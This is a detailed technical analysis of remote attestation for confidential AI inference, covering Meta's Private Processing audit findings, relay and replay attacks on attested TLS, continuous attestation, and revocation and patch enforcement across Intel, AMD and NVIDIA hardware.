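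Private Processing uses all three ideas. The phone supplies a nonce. The signed list of withdrawn releases works much like an epoch value, because the report covers the server's copy of the list and the list's signature expires after 24 hours. Other expiry dates require a clock that the host can't set. According to Meta's October 2026 white paper, the virtual machine gets an authenticated time over the network as it starts, then counts forward using Secure TSC, an AMD counter that the hypervisor can't influence. When the orchestrator checks other machines, it uses the later of its own time and the phone's, so an attacker who wants to use an expired release has to make both clocks show a time before it expired.

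### How one break-in could have lasted indefinitely

The Trail of Bits auditors found that, in Meta's original design, a server's attestation report contained neither a timestamp nor a random value from the client to show that the report was fresh (finding TOB-WAPI-7).

An attacker who once broke into a single confidential virtual machine, for example through a side channel that leaked its keys, could have copied the report and the matching private key, then presented that report from any computer. The phone would have found AMD's signature, the expected software, and a certificate whose key matched the report, because all of these had been genuine on the original machine. It would then have sent the user's messages to the attacker.

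TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, normally limits the harm from such a theft by using new keys for each connection, so stolen session keys expose only one conversation. Trail of Bits points out that without freshness, one successful theft became "a permanent backdoor". The attacker would still have had to direct users' traffic to the false server, which would have been difficult for outsiders but perhaps not for an insider who controlled Meta's load balancers. The false server could also have run any model, so the flaw affected integrity as well as confidentiality.

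Meta fixed this by including the TLS client random, a number that the phone picks at random for each connection, in every report. A report copied from an earlier connection therefore contains the wrong number. In slides from April 2026, Sardar (2026) nevertheless describes Meta's system as lacking freshness, because it uses this TLS nonce instead of a separate one for attestation. The objection looks weak with regard to replay, since a separate nonce would also protect against it only if the phone chose a new one for each connection.

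Trail of Bits recommended a stronger design, in which the machine attests to a value derived from the TLS handshake (the exchange of messages that opens a connection). A nonce is enough to stop replay attacks, but stopping relay attacks requires a design like this.

### Why a nonce does not stop a relay

A correct nonce shows that a genuine machine made the report after the client chose the nonce, but not that the client is connected to that machine.

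Suppose a client connects to an attacker's server and sends a nonce. The attacker passes the nonce to an honest machine, which returns a report containing it, and the attacker gives that report to the client. The signature, measurements and nonce are all correct. If nothing in the report identifies the connection, the attacker only has to receive the client's traffic and be able to request a report from the honest machine, without a stolen key or physical access to that machine. The attacker can then read the client's requests and answer them with any model. The TEE.fail research used a borrowed GPU report in much the same way.

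The report has to include something that differs between the client's connection to the attacker and the attacker's connection to the honest machine. A better nonce wouldn't help, since the attacker forwards whatever number the client chooses.

### Tying the report to the encrypted connection

In a TLS handshake, the client and server each choose a secret number and send the other a value computed from it. Each then combines its own number with the value it received to compute a shared secret. An eavesdropper who sees only the two values can't compute the shared secret.

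A small example shows how this exposes a relay. Each party picks a secret number, raises 7 to that power, and sends the remainder after dividing by 997. The client picks 3 and sends 343, the honest machine picks 4 and sends 407, and an attacker between them picks 5 and sends 855 to both.

| Connection | First party computes | Second party computes | Shared secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Client and honest machine, directly | 407^3 | 343^4 | 9 |
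| Client and attacker | 855^3 | 343^5 | 96 |
| Attacker and honest machine | 407^5 | 855^4 | 326 |

If the report includes a digest of the shared secret, the honest machine signs a digest of 326, but the client expects a digest of 96 and refuses the connection. With numbers of realistic size, the attacker has no practical way to make the two secrets match.

Many systems put a digest of the server's public key in the attestation report. The server has to sign the handshake with the matching private key, so an attacker who only forwards the report can't complete the handshake. *A Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation in Confidential Computing Environments* (Spina, Warner and colleagues, 2026), a draft from the American non-profit MITRE and two companies, calls this binding "transitively sound", arguing that only the holder of the attested private key can complete the handshake and derive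 the session keys. This is correct as long as the private key never leaves the TEE, so the draft also requires providers to disclose how they protect the key.

### Attesting during the handshake or after it

A server can present its report during the handshake, usually inside its certificate, or afterward. Private Processing does it during the handshake, so the phone checks the report before sending any message text.

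TLS uses all the handshake messages up to the server's last one to derive the keys that protect requests and answers. Such a report is part of one of those messages, so it can't contain a digest of the keys, because they depend on the report.

A report made after the handshake doesn't have this problem. A TLS function called an exporter gives both ends of a connection the same value, derived from that connection's secrets, and the machine can put this value in its report. An attacker in the middle has two connections with different exporter values, and the honest machine's software signs only the value from its own connection. *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems*, an April 2026 message to an IETF mailing list, says that evidence remains open to relay unless an exporter ties it to the connection.

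Attesting after the handshake requires the client to hold back its data until it has checked the report, and usually adds another exchange of messages. But the same method can be reused later on the same connection. According to the mailing-list message, any service that attests repeatedly needs this method anyway, so attesting during the handshake only adds complexity.

### Seven bindings tested with a proof tool

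In a paper accepted for ESORICS 2026, a computer security conference, Sardar and colleagues examined seven ways to tie a report to a connection during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that searches a model of a protocol for attacks by someone who controls the network.

| | What the report contains | Where the researchers found it in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The client's TLS nonce | Meta, according to slides from April and July 2026 |
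| 2 | A separate attestation nonce | |
| 3 | The early exporter, a value derived at the start of the handshake | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a prototype from the Confidential Computing Consortium, and Meta's updated specification |
| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An earlier IETF draft |

The July slides, by Sardar (2026), state the condition that a secure binding has to meet:

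for all ev, x and y: ClientX(ev, x) ∧ ServerX(ev, y) → x = y

Here, ev is the evidence, x is a secret of the client's connection, and y is the corresponding secret of the connection the server produced ev for. If the client accepts ev, x and y must be equal. In the example above, the relay breaks this condition because x is 96 and y is 326.

The researchers tested the condition for the shared secret, the handshake encryption keys, and the keys that encrypt application data such as requests and answers. None of the seven bindings secured the application data. Cocos AI, one of the affected vendors, says in its response, *TLS and TEEs*, that the analysis showed that existing implementations, including its own, don't achieve even the weakest of the three levels.

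The attacker in this analysis controls the network and has the private key that the server uses for the handshake, but not the processor's attestation key. The handshake key might leak through an attack on memory, or software might generate a predictable one. Sardar and colleagues give the example of a cloned virtual machine whose random number generator starts from the same state as the original's.

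The researchers propose tying the evidence to the handshake keys by adding a new cryptographic binder and changing the message in which the server signs the handshake. They doubt that attestation during the handshake can secure the application keys alone, and the order of the messages is a good reason for that doubt. They urge developers to attest after the handshake instead.

### How much the leaked key matters

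The main question about this result is how likely the connection key is to leak. Someone who can copy it from a virtual machine's memory may also be able to read the user's messages there, in which case a relay adds little risk to confidentiality. It adds more risk to integrity, because reading a machine's memory doesn't let an attacker change its answers, but a stolen connection key lets the attacker answer in its place.

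A dishonest provider with physical access could fit this description. Chuang and colleagues recovered keys from OpenSSL inside an AMD confidential virtual machine by recording memory traffic. But if the server creates a new key for each connection, the attacker has to extract it before the client times out. ProVerif's model doesn't include that time limit, so the proof shows that the bindings fail once the key leaks, but not whether an attacker could extract the key in time.

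The published vulnerability is also narrower than the research. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-33697* lists Cocos AI versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 as affected, on both AMD and Intel machines, and rates the severity 7.5 out of 10. The rating in Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) assumes a complex attack by someone with local access and some privileges.

Sardar and colleagues compare this score with the 5.9 for Fabricked and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest parts of confidential computing. The comparison isn't convincing, because their table has no score for TEE.fail, a physical attack that lets an attacker forge any Intel quote. TEE.fail has no score because the chip makers consider physical attacks out of scope.

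### Diversion attacks

In a diversion attack, the client's connection ends at a compromised machine that produces its own evidence, whereas a relay uses an honest machine's report. Sardar's *RATS Security Considerations* assumes an attacker who controls the network and has the attestation key of a machine anywhere in the world. The attacker redirects the client's connection from the intended provider to that machine. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) analysed these attacks before the work on relays.

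In a talk in Brussels, Usama and Peg (2026) gave two reasons why diversion works. Some designs have no ordinary web certificate, so nothing authenticates the provider. The measurements also don't include the server's hostname, so a client can't tell from them that it has reached a different data centre.

Tying the report to the connection doesn't stop an attacker from diverting the client to a compromised machine, because that machine is at the other end of the connection and the attacker can sign any value the client expects. The client needs to know whose machine it has reached. An ordinary certificate from a recognised authority can show this if the attacker is an outsider, but it doesn't protect against a dishonest provider, which has a valid certificate for its own name.

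The relay analysis assumed that designers had already prevented diversion. Its attacks therefore still work against a service that authenticates the provider correctly.

### How the affected companies responded

Several developers have accepted the findings. Cocos AI acknowledged the problem publicly in February 2026, published an advisory in March, and published two more in August, both rated 9.1. Even the strongest binding is useless if the client doesn't check it, and one of the August advisories concerned this simpler mistake. On AMD machines, Cocos AI's software could accept a report whose binding field was empty or missing.

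The Confidential Computing Consortium's prototype was archived in July, and an IETF draft on attested TLS was withdrawn. Privasys, another developer of confidential computing software, published five advisories on 3 September. The next day, it switched two of its libraries from attestation during the handshake to attestation after it.

In their September 2026 draft, Sardar and colleagues say that, of the implementations they know of, Meta's and Edgeless Systems' Contrast remain vulnerable. Edgeless had acknowledged the weakness on 29 July in an advisory titled *Remote attestation is susceptible to relay attacks*, with a severity of 7.4. If the draft is right, the company had not fixed it by September. The draft also counts a more severe Edgeless advisory among its results, but that one concerns policies that fail to detect some substituted software images, so the draft's totals overstate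 how many relay flaws researchers have found.

Meta doesn't appear to have answered the claim publicly. Its October white paper, published after the draft, describes tying the report to the connection through the phone's nonce and a public key created for that request. Neither is a secret shared by the two ends of the connection, so the analysis should still apply if the private key leaks.

The white paper says that including the public key in the attestation report proves that the confidential virtual machine generated it and that only that machine can use the connection. But the report alone can't show this, so a verifier must rely on the measured agent to handle the private key properly. An attacker would also need to extract the new key while the phone was waiting for the connection. This makes the remaining weakness much narrower than TOB-WAPI-7, where one stolen key worked against every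 later user.

A successful relay could affect more than one request. Meta says the attested connection can also establish secrets for other protocols, such as those that encrypt calls and chats. An attacker at the end of that connection would learn those secrets too.

### Load balancers and resumed connections

A client can check the binding only if its TLS connection reaches the TEE. Many load balancers, web firewalls and content delivery networks end the client's connection and open another to the server. The client then sees the intermediary's public key, which doesn't match the one in the report. Spina and colleagues say this affects most real deployments.

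An intermediary that can read requests can also send them to another model. The MITRE draft recommends load balancers that pass encrypted traffic through without ending the connection. Alternatively, the client and the TEE can set up a second encrypted channel inside the first. A provider could also attest the intermediary, but the client would then have to trust another machine. In Private Processing, the relay and load balancer only forward encrypted messages, and the TLS connection ends inside the confidential virtual machine.

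TLS also lets a client resume an earlier session without repeating the full handshake. The new connection has fresh encryption keys, but the client may still rely on the original attestation, however old it is. The MITRE draft suggests disabling resumption, limiting how long clients can use it, or checking the machine's current status before sending data.

A client resuming a session can send data with its first message, before the handshake finishes. An attacker who records this early data can send it again, perhaps to another machine that shares the same resumption keys. The draft tells developers to turn this feature off or reject early data where attestation matters.

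### A report describes one moment

Even a perfectly bound report can't show what happens after the client checks it. The software could change before it answers the first request, or during a connection that lasts for hours. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

Meta reduces this risk by loading the application container only once, when the virtual machine starts, so it has to restart the machine to load a different version. This prevents ordinary updates from changing the application after the check, but an intruder who finds a flaw in the running software could still alter the application.

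Meta also produces a new report for each connection request. The report contains a new key, but its launch digest still dates from startup, so Meta goes too far in saying that new reports ensure clients can maintain trust in the machines at all times. To detect changes made after startup, a machine has to measure its running software again as well as sign a new report.

The MITRE draft proposes doing this throughout a machine's life, using three layers of evidence. The first covers the processor and firmware, and the second covers the software images. The third covers running software, including the kernel's structures in memory and the system calls and network connections that programs make. A component inside the TEE compares the evidence with reference values and publishes a result of pass, alert or fail. The raw evidence stays inside the TEE because it can be private and may amount to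 gigabytes.

Each published result includes the time and a counter that goes up by one with each message, and a signature covers both. A verifier prevents replay by rejecting any message whose counter isn't higher than the last one it saw. The draft calls the counter values "epoch IDs", but they count one machine's messages, unlike the shared epoch values of RFC 9334. After a restart, the counter starts over and the verifier must repeat the full attestation.

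An attacker might suppress a failure message instead of forging a pass. The draft therefore treats silence as failure and recommends waiting no longer than twice the reporting interval for a message.

### How long a change can go unseen

Suppose a machine measures its software every T minutes and each result takes a time d to reach the verifier. In the worst case, someone changes the software just after a measurement. If the change lasts and the next measurement detects it, the verifier learns of it after at most

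T + d

If the attacker blocks all further messages, the verifier has to wait until twice the interval has passed since the last good result arrived. The change can then go unseen for up to

2T + d

Other systems may keep trusting the machine for longer. The draft recommends that credentials issued based on an attestation last no more than two to three reporting intervals. A machine that renewed a three-interval credential just before losing the verifier's trust could use that credential until 5T + d after the change, unless someone revoked it. The table assumes each result takes 10 seconds to arrive.

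| Measurement interval | Machine reports the change | Attacker blocks the messages | Last credential expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1 min 10 s | 2 min 10 s | 5 min 10 s |
| 5 minutes | 5 min 10 s | 10 min 10 s | 25 min 10 s |
| 1 hour | 1 h 10 s | 2 h 10 s | 5 h 10 s |

These limits don't apply to a change the attacker reverses before the next measurement. With measurements every five minutes, a dishonest provider could use an unapproved system prompt for four and a half minutes, then restore the approved one for the last 30 seconds. Measurements on a fixed schedule would never detect this, even if every one covered the prompt.

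Unannounced checks would work much better. The MITRE draft recommends that verifiers be able to request a measurement at any time. A check at a random moment would have a 90% chance of finding the unapproved prompt, and three independent checks would have only a 0.1% chance of all missing it. These figures assume that the provider can't restore the approved prompt between receiving the request and taking the measurement. The measured software would have to prevent that swap, since a prompt can be changed quickly.

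### What repeated attestation misses

More frequent checks don't help if the measurements omit what changed. In the MITRE draft's design, a model's weights are checked when the machine decrypts them, so later reports can repeat that result without examining the copy in GPU memory. The draft also notes that GPU makers have no standard way to report how a GPU behaves while it runs.

Another difficulty is that much inference software is written in Python. According to the draft, its file measurements work best for compiled programs and may miss scripts that a program loads or generates while running. Its monitoring of system calls and network connections can catch some of the effects of missed scripts. But by the draft's own account, an attacker may alter a value in memory without causing unusual system calls or connections. A changed sampling setting or routing rule could therefore go unnoticed.

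The component that checks the evidence can also be wrong. If someone loosens its rules, it can sign a pass for altered software every few minutes. The draft recommends including a digest of those rules in the evidence so that a verifier can tell which rules the component applied.

Repeated attestation doesn't stop an attacker with an extracted attestation key, who can sign a new false report for every request. Faults in memory protection can also let an attacker forge new reports. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* describes an attack that requires a device costing less than $200, brief physical access and control of the server's software. The device drops some writes to memory, so the processor reads old encrypted data as if it were current. On Intel TDX, the researchers took full control of protected virtual machines and forged attestations.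 The effect on AMD SEV-SNP was more limited. They say a simple software patch can't fix the problem, because these systems don't check whether the data they read from memory is the latest version.

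## Revocation and security patch levels

When someone discovers a stolen key or a firmware flaw, verifiers have to start rejecting reports they would have accepted before. This withdrawal of trust is called revocation, and it can apply to one processor's key, a firmware version or a software release. Each chip maker has its own methods for revoking keys and firmware, while the operator of a service, such as Meta, revokes its own software releases.

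| What loses trust | Intel | AMD | NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One device's key | A revocation list of processor certificates | A revocation list for the intermediate keys that certify processors | An online check of the GPU's certificates |
| A firmware version | Signed data on which patch levels are current | A different signing key for each patch level, with minimum versions in security bulletins | A signed manifest for each version; the verifier decides which versions to permit |

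### Withdrawing one processor's key

A certificate revocation list is a signed file containing the serial numbers of certificates that their issuer no longer considers valid. Intel issues these lists for its provisioning certification keys (PCKs), which certify a processor's attestation keys. A verifier downloads the list, checks Intel's signature, and searches the list for the PCK certificate used to authenticate the quote it received. Each entry revokes only one processor's key, so other machines still pass this check.

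Intel used these lists after TEE.fail. The researchers had set up a bot that forged attestations with a genuine Intel key. Intel updated its lists and asked everyone who verifies quotes to download a version issued after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025. The bot's quotes should fail against the updated lists. Intel did not say how many keys it had revoked. AMD and NVIDIA had no such key to revoke, since the researchers did not extract either company's attestation keys.

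AMD's method is less precise. WhatsApp's app has built-in revocation lists for AMD's intermediate keys, but each intermediate key certifies many processors. Revoking one to block a single chip whose key had leaked would also block every uncompromised chip it certified. Hess and colleagues found in 2025 that signing keys extracted from SEV-SNP processors were freely available online, and that AMD was still issuing seven-year certificates for those chips (finding TOB-WAPI-10). WhatsApp's app would have accepted a report signed with one of those keys. Meta responded by publishing the identities of its own machines in a log.

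The auditors also advised Meta not to use the signing keys that a cloud provider can load into AMD's chips, because one compromised chip could leak such a key. If many machines share the key, revoking it would take all of them out of service.

NVIDIA's online check can give a verifier newer information than a list downloaded last week, but the verifier needs a working connection to NVIDIA's service or to someone who can pass on a recent signed response.

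### A patch level reported by the firmware itself

Withdrawing a firmware version works only if the verifier can find out which version a machine is running. On AMD machines, the firmware writes the patch level into each attestation report, and AMD writes it into the certificate for the key that signs the report.

At the time of the Trail of Bits audit, WhatsApp's app read the security patch level only from the attestation report (TOB-WAPI-8, rated high severity). In the auditors' scenario, a Meta engineer has an AMD chip with old firmware. A flaw in that firmware, known since 2021, lets unauthorised code run on the secure processor. That code can put anything in a report, including the expected launch digest and the latest version numbers. The chip signs the report with its real key for the old patch level, and the engineer presents the matching certificate. That certificate contains the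 old version number, but the app never compared it with the report.

The certificate is harder to falsify because AMD signs it, so the attacker would need AMD's intermediate key to change the version number. The attacker can't use a genuine certificate for newer firmware either, because it contains a different public key, and the hash chain that produces AMD's keys prevents old firmware from computing the matching private key.

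Suppose that a verifier requires version 4 and checks both places.

| What the attacker has | Version in the report | Version in the certificate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of version 3 firmware | 3 | 3 | Rejected, because the version is too old |
| Control of version 3 firmware | 4 | 3 | Rejected, because the versions differ |
| Control of version 3 firmware | 4 | 4 | Rejected, because the signature doesn't match the certificate |
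| A key extracted at version 4 | 4 | 4 | Accepted |

Meta resolved the finding before launch. But as the last row shows, the check doesn't help against a key extracted at the current patch level, because the report and the certificate match and both correctly describe the chip that once held the key.

Raising the minimum to version 5 would make that key useless too, even if nobody knew it had been stolen. AMD's design can retire all stolen keys from earlier patch levels at once, which a revocation list can't do. This works only if the thief can't also extract the chip's new key and doesn't have the chip's root seed, which Shen and Qin obtained for a Milan chip.

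Version numbers also don't record every fix. For Fabricked, AMD lists a mitigation bit as well as a minimum version for its EPYC 7003 processors. Another fix, against attacks that make two memory addresses refer to the same location, appears only as a flag in the report's platform information. Hess and colleagues found that neither WhatsApp's app nor the virtual machine checked this flag (TOB-WAPI-9). A verifier should read such flags only after confirming that the firmware is recent enough to trust, because compromised firmware can set them to any value.

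### From discovery to enforcement

Withdrawing a firmware version can take a long time, as the Fabricked attack shows. In this attack, a hostile host gets an AMD processor to report a false launch digest. Schlüter and colleagues reported it to AMD on 3 August 2025.

| Stage | Dates for Fabricked | Does a vulnerable machine still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery: researchers tell AMD | 3 August 2025 | Yes |
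| Embargo: AMD and the researchers keep the flaw secret | Until 14 April 2026 | Yes |
| Patch: AMD releases new firmware for its main server processors | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | Yes |
| New reference level: AMD publishes the flaw and the minimum versions | 14 April 2026 | Yes |
| Grace period: operators install the firmware | Up to each verifier | Yes |
| Enforcement: the verifier requires the new version | Up to each verifier | No |

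The embargo lasted 254 days. Some of the fixes existed for the last 139 of those days, but outsiders had no public reason to require them. A verifier that gave operators another 30 days after the announcement would have accepted vulnerable machines for 284 days after AMD learned of the flaw, in addition to the time the flaw had existed unnoticed.

An embargo is reasonable because publishing an attack before the fix is ready makes it available to everyone, and most owners get AMD's fixes only after a server manufacturer has built them into its own update. For one line of embedded processors, AMD still had no version number for the fix when it published the notice. But an embargo doesn't protect against an attacker who has found the flaw independently. Intel's processors had a similar problem with Downfall, a flaw disclosed in 2023 after an embargo of nearly 12 months, and outsiders couldn't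 easily tell whether anyone had used it in the meantime.

After disclosure, how quickly a verifier enforces the new minimum depends on how the verifier is updated. AMD announces the minimum in a bulletin, and somebody has to copy it into the verifier's policy. In Private Processing, according to Meta, the minimum is part of the phone app, so raising it means releasing a new version and waiting for users to install it. The orchestrator may hold the machines that run the model to a stricter minimum, but only the phone checks the orchestrator. A phone with an old app could therefore accept an orchestrator with vulnerable firmware, and a compromised orchestrator could skip its checks of the other machines.

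Hess and colleagues advised Meta to install AMD firmware fixes as soon as AMD discloses a flaw, and to make the installation verifiable to outsiders through the transparency logs. An auditor could then at least establish when the vulnerable period ended.

### Intel's twelve-month grace period

Intel publishes its minimum versions as signed data, called TCB info, that a verifier can download. The TCB info lists the patch levels for a type of processor and gives each a status, such as "UpToDate" or "OutOfDate". When Intel fixes a flaw, it issues new TCB info and new processor certificates in a process called TCB recovery.

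Intel recommends a grace period because immediate enforcement could deny service to a large share of users whose machines are not yet updated. Some updates are also disruptive. Operators can sometimes install a new TDX module while the machine is running, but other fixes need new motherboard firmware and a full restart.

During the grace period, two sets of data are valid at once. A verifier that asks for the "early" set gets the new requirements on the day of disclosure. One that asks for the "standard" set, or doesn't specify, gets them 12 months later. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* gives these dates for three recoveries:

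| Recovery | Disclosure, and "early" data | "Standard" data, the default |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 13 May 2025 | 13 May 2026 |
| 20 | 12 August 2025 | 12 August 2026 |
| 21, for TDX only | 10 February 2026 | 10 February 2027 |

Recovery 21 fixed faults that allowed out-of-bounds memory reads and writes. On this schedule, a verifier using the default data can still rate a TDX machine without the fix "UpToDate" in October 2026, eight months after Intel disclosed the faults. The status then means only that the machine met the August 2025 requirements.

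*Act now* (Beekman, 2025) also reports that Intel signed different versions of the data in the same way, so a verifier couldn't tell from the signature whether it had the newest one. This mattered little when valid versions were at most six weeks apart, but the gap grew to as much as six months for the March 2024 recovery and 12 months for the November 2024 one. A provider could therefore leave a machine unpatched for a year after disclosure without its customers being able to tell. Beekman's employer, Fortanix, sells attestation products and so benefits from the warning, but Intel changed its system after Fortanix raised the matter in September 2024.

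Intel now publishes a signed list of evaluation numbers, which increase by one with each recovery. Scott_R_Intel, in *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes*, explains that a verifier can compare the number in its data with the latest one, or request the data for a particular recovery. Using the number this way helps a customer that considers 12 months too long but can't demand the newest patch on the first day. The customer could, for instance, move to each new number after 60 days.

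### SGX.Fail and what has changed since

Patches were hard to enforce even before these rules existed. In *SGX.Fail* (2022), van Schaik, Seto and colleagues examined how well Intel's updates protected real products that relied on SGX. One was the Secret blockchain, later also a target of TEE.fail. In August 2022, Intel disclosed ÆPIC Leak, a flaw that exposed secrets from SGX enclaves. A vulnerable machine could still join Secret's network after the disclosure, and the researchers used one to obtain the network's master key. They attributed such failures to Intel's long update schedules and the manual work updates required, which left vendors choosing between security and keeping their customers connected.

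Many SGX products then relied on an attestation service run by Intel, which has since retired it. Verifiers now download Intel's data and apply their own policy. They can reject an unpatched machine on the day a vulnerability is disclosed, but if they keep the default settings, they can accept it for a year. The problem described in *SGX.Fail*, that unpatched machines can still pass attestation, therefore remains for services that don't set their own deadline. *TEE.fail* has since shown that installing every patch on time isn't enough to make attestations trustworthy.

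### What a status leaves open

Accepting only the status "UpToDate" is simple, but it rejects some machines that have all the updates. Intel gives the status "ConfigurationNeeded" to a machine with a setting that a flaw makes risky, such as hyper-threading, which lets two programs share a processor core. "SWHardeningNeeded" means the software inside the enclave has to include its own protection against a flaw. Intel's data can't show whether it does, so a verifier has to examine the measured software.

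In the documentation for its Trust Authority service, Intel advises checking the status, comparing the date of the machine's patch level with an acceptable grace period, and looking at which security advisories apply. The date lets an auditor set a limit of 90 days without tracking each recovery by number.

Mistakes in Intel's verification library or data can make a machine look more or less secure than it is. From late 2024, the library could leave out advisories about the TDX module, and Intel released a fix about a year later. The status and date remained correct, so only verifiers that relied on the list of advisories were at risk. Intel also found that its data wrongly required new motherboard firmware for some older processors when an operating system update would have been enough. Honest machines received a worse status than they should have until Intel corrected the data. An auditor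 should find out what caused a poor status before treating it as evidence of dishonesty.

Once Intel stops servicing a processor, it also stops assessing it for flaws. Intel says that after the next recovery, a verifier that uses the newest data will not return a positive result for a machine with that processor. This is sensible, because an "UpToDate" status would mean little for a processor that nobody examines.

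### Old revocation data from an untrusted source

Revocation data is signed but often reaches the verifier through a third party, such as a cache run by the cloud provider. An attacker who controls the cache can't remove a key from the list, but can supply a genuine list from before the revocation, which has a valid signature and doesn't include the stolen key. The sample tool distributed with the TEE.fail bot has the same problem without any attack on a cache. It contains a list from before November 2025, and Intel says the tool still accepts the forged quotes.

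If each revocation list has an expiry date, an attacker can use the last list that omits a stolen key only until that list expires. With a shorter validity period, verifiers need new lists more often, and an outage affects them sooner. A verifier can also remember the date of the newest list it has seen and refuse older ones, but an attacker can still withhold the next list.

Building the revocation list into the verifier, as WhatsApp does for AMD's intermediate keys, prevents an attacker from controlling it. But the list changes only when the app is updated, so a user who hasn't updated for six months relies on six-month-old revocation data.

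A verifier needs a rule for when it can't download revocation data. If it accepts the report anyway, an attacker with a revoked key can get a forged report accepted by blocking the download. If it rejects the report, a fault at the vendor's service can interrupt every customer's work, and so can an attacker who blocks the download.

Suppose revocation data is available 99.9% of the time. Refusing attestations when it is unavailable lowers the share of honest servers that pass only from 100% to 99.9%. But for a provider that has a revoked key and can block the data because it controls the network, it lowers the chance of passing from 100% to zero. An auditor should refuse, since it can usually try again an hour later. A consumer service loses more from an interruption and might accept data up to a fixed age, such as a day, but it should refuse after that, because otherwise an attacker could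 evade the revocation check by blocking new data.

### Thefts that nobody knows about

Intel could revoke the TEE.fail key because the researchers had announced the theft and released forged quotes. A thief who wanted to keep using a key would do neither. Reports signed with a copied key show no sign of the theft, and the processor it came from keeps working normally, so the vendor has no reason to revoke the key. Intel asks anyone who suspects misuse of a genuine key to contact its security team, but the quote itself gives no grounds for suspicion.

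In the earlier example, one dishonest provider in 20 had an extracted key, and a pass raised the auditor's confidence from 90% to about 99.4%. Suppose that vendors discover and revoke one extracted key in ten. Dishonest providers then pass 4.5% of the time instead of 5%, the likelihood ratio rises from 20 to about 22, and the auditor's confidence after a pass rises to 99.5%. The gain is tiny because vendors can't revoke the extracted keys they haven't discovered, and providers with those keys still pass.

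Revocation also calls old attestation reports into question. A revoked key may have signed thousands of reports, and the verifier usually can't tell which of them were signed before the key was stolen. A nonce helps to date a signature but doesn't show who made it. An auditor who has kept reports as evidence would have to disregard all those signed with the key since the earliest date someone could have copied it.

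That date may be before the current owner bought the processor. Elod, a customer evaluating Intel's TDX, raised this on the company's forum in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK*. Elod pointed out that someone could extract a key months or years before a server goes into service, for example from a second-hand processor, and use it later. Elod asked how to give such a machine a new key, how long verifiers would keep accepting the old one, and whether inspecting the server and then locking it up would restore trust. The post had received no reply.

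After a key is stolen, an update that changed the machine's key would help if the thief no longer had access to the machine, and locking up the machine would make a second theft harder. But the copied key would keep working for as long as verifiers accepted the old patch level, which under Intel's defaults could be a year. An owner who knew which key was at risk could ask Intel to revoke it sooner, but one who was only being careful with a second-hand processor would have nothing specific to report. None of this applies if the owner is the suspected thief, because the owner decides who can open the server.

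### How Private Processing withdraws its own releases

Fixing a flaw in a software release requires neither a new key nor new firmware, but verifiers still have to stop accepting the flawed release. At the time of the 2025 audit, Private Processing had no time limit for doing so. Hess and colleagues described how an engineer could redeploy a virtual machine image with a published vulnerability after Meta had replaced it, route users to it and extract their data (TOB-WAPI-21). The phone would have accepted the image because it was genuine and in the log.

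They suggested putting a version number in each image and a minimum version in the app. For the longer term, they recommended that Cloudflare's signatures expire after 24 hours, so Meta would have to resubmit each release daily for as long as it wanted to use it.

Meta chose expiry dates based on how often it updates each kind of item. Base images expire within weeks, but models, which Meta updates irregularly, remain valid for months. Both periods start at the timestamp in Cloudflare's signature.

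Months is a long time for someone who wants to know which model is answering. A provider could return to an earlier model, perhaps to save money, and its digest would still pass. The phone's check shows only that Meta logged the model recently enough, not that it is the latest model or the one an auditor tested.

Meta can also withdraw a release before it expires. It keeps one revocation list for all its releases and publishes a new version every three hours, with a Cloudflare signature that is valid for 24 hours. The phone refuses the connection if the server's copy of the list is missing or expired, or if the list includes anything the server has loaded. A host can therefore stop the service by withholding the list, but can't get phones to accept a withdrawn release that way.

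A hostile host can, however, keep using the previous list until its signature expires. If Meta withdraws a release and immediately publishes a new list, the previous one is at most three hours old, so its signature remains valid for another 21 to 24 hours. The host could keep running the withdrawn release for that long, which is far less than the weeks or months it would otherwise have before the release expired.

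The list protects users against accidents and against intruders who try to use an old release. It protects them much less against Meta, which decides what goes on it. Outsiders can still inspect the logged lists, so a researcher who reports a serious flaw can see whether Meta has withdrawn the release. Meta says it will consider switching off Private Processing if a hardware flaw weakens the system's guarantees and no fix is close. That decision would also be Meta's, so a customer or regulator who wanted an earlier cut-off would have to set it in their own verifier.

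## Evidence from outside the attestation: known machines, location and output tests

To catch a forger whose key nobody has reported stolen, a verifier needs evidence that the forger can't produce with that key. This evidence could come from a record of which machines the operator owns, from someone who knows where those machines are, or from the model's answers.

### When a second check adds something

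For a dishonest serving stack, the probability of passing two checks is

P(both pass) = P(first passes) × P(second passes, given that the first has passed)

The last factor determines how much the second check adds. If whatever gets a provider past the first check always gets it past the second too, this factor is 1 and the second check adds nothing, however thorough it looks.

The TEE.fail attack on BuilderNet shows how easily a verifier can overlook that one piece of evidence depends on another. BuilderNet's verifier required an Intel quote and evidence from a virtual TPM supplied by Microsoft's Azure cloud. It trusted the TPM's signing key on the basis of the Intel quote, so the TPM evidence added no independent assurance from Microsoft. Chuang and colleagues could already forge the quote, so they could forge one that authenticated a key of their own and use that key to sign the TPM evidence.

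Microsoft also certifies the keys of these virtual TPMs, according to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*. If a verifier requires such a certificate, a forger needs a key that Microsoft has certified, which a stolen Intel key can't provide.

### Lists of permitted processors

The leaked AMD keys that WhatsApp's app would once have accepted (finding TOB-WAPI-10) show why it matters which machine signed a report. In the scenario that Hess and colleagues describe, Meta engineers put such a key on their own server, place that server between users and the real service, and read the users' messages. The engineers could also answer with any model they liked.

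The auditors recommended that the app accept only listed processors, or that Meta set up its own certificate authority to certify each of its hosts. They warned that the chip identifier and patch level in the attestation report can be false, so the app should read the identifier from AMD's certificate.

Meta considers its public log of host identities sufficient because outsiders can search it for chips whose keys have leaked. The auditors marked the finding as partially resolved, and Meta plans to add a cryptographic check of the host in a later design. The log can stop a phone from connecting to an unlisted machine only if the app checks it. Otherwise, someone has to detect the connection afterwards by comparing the log with the attestation data that users export.

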